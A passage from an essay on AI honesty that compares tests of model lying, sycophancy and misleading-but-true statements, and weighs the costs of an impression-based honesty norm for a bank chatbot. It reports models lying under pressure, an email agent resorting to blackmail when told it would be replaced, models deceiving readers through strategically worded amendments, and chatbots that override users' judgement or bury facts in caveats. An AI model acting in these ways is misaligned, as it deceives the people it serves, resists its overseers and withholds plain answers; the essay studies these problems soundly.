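The MASK benchmark, which Richard Ren and colleagues published in 2025, uses a definition of lying close to Mahon's. They first asked a model neutral questions to find out what it believed. They then pressured it to say something else, for example by giving it the job of defending a company's reputation, and checked whether its statement contradicted its earlier answers. Many leading models of the time lied in roughly 20% to 60% of cases.

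This method separates lying from ignorance, because a model that is mistaken gives the same wrong answer both times. It also offers a practical reply to Avraham, since it only compares two sets of answers and needs no theory of machine thought. But MASK doesn't count an evasive answer as a lie. Suppose a festival has cheated its customers, and someone asks its chatbot whether it did. The chatbot evades the question by replying, "Thousands of people had a weekend they'll never forget." If the person takes this as a denial, the score doesn't count the false belief that results.

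Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA*, wrote a set of principles, adapted partly from Claude's constitution, and had the open model Qwen 3.6-27B invent dilemmas based on them. They then trained the model on its own best responses, which it judged itself. They also tested it for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. In this test, a user challenges the model's answer to a factual question, and the score is how often the model ends up with the correct answer. After training, the score rose from 84.2% to 86.3%.

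The same training had a much larger effect on a test in which an email agent learns that the company plans to replace it. The agent resorted to blackmail and other unethical actions in 79.1% of cases before the training and 3.8% after. The sycophancy score had less room to improve, but the contrast is a reason not to treat success on one safety test as evidence of honesty in general. The sycophancy score also depends on knowledge as well as honesty, because a model that gives a wrong answer and sincerely sticks to it fails, just like one that abandons a correct answer to please the user.

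Research on misleading truths is closer to genevat da'at. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* cites a study by Dogra and colleagues in which language models misled readers by phrasing legislation strategically, without writing anything false. The models acted as lobbyists, drafting amendments that would help a particular company while hiding the company's identity. Other language models tried to identify the company. When the researchers let the lobbyists revise their wording, the rate of successful deception rose by up to 40 percentage points. The study does measure whether readers missed the truth, but those readers were AI systems, and a legislator might have been more or less suspicious.

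None of these tests measures false beliefs in people. The experiments on political persuasion measured people's opinions, but people can change their opinions for good reasons, so a change doesn't show that anyone deceived them.

The bank could measure false beliefs directly by showing 200 people the sentence about the nine good years and asking what $10,000 would have become. Suppose 140 of them, or 70%, say more than $10,000. Some people would misread any wording, so the bank also needs a second group of 200, who see the same sentence followed by "but it is down 38% overall". If 10 of them, or 5%, make the same mistake, the shorter answer has misled about 65 people in every 100. Levine recommended this kind of test for advertisements.

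### What an impression-based norm costs

A test like this takes time and money, and the bank can't repeat it for every sentence its chatbot writes. Checking for false statements is much easier. An auditor with the fund's records can read thousands of conversations and mark each claim as true or false, without knowing anything about the customers. A second auditor should get nearly the same result. Under an impression-based norm, the auditors might disagree about what customers understood.

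They might both be right, because the same answer can mislead one customer and not another. A fund manager who reads "It rose in nine of the last ten years" will infer that there was one bad year and ask how bad it was. A company therefore can't rely on a list of forbidden sentences. It can have the model consider what each user seems to know, but if the model guesses wrong, it will mislead some users and irritate others by explaining what they already understand.

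More seriously, a model that guesses what users think may also replace their judgement with its own. OpenAI gives a similar warning about a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes from the new Model Spec. If a user says that he is buying the fund, the model might assume that he doesn't understand the risk and lecture him about it, when he has read the accounts and is betting on a recovery. It would do better to mention the loss once and ask whether he has seen it.

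A rule against false impressions could also lead a chatbot to add too many caveats. Even saying that the fund is down 38% might mislead someone about inflation, fees, tax or the performance of rival funds. If the chatbot mentions all of these, the customer may stop reading before he reaches the loss, so caveats can hide the truth as effectively as leaving it out. Rava limited how far a wine seller must go to prevent later deception, and a company needs a similar limit.

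The customer's question largely determines what the chatbot has to tell him. He asked how the fund had done, so the chatbot should give him the overall result and can leave tax for later. Removing a false impression doesn't always make an answer longer, since "It's down 38% over ten years" is shorter than the sentence about the nine good years.
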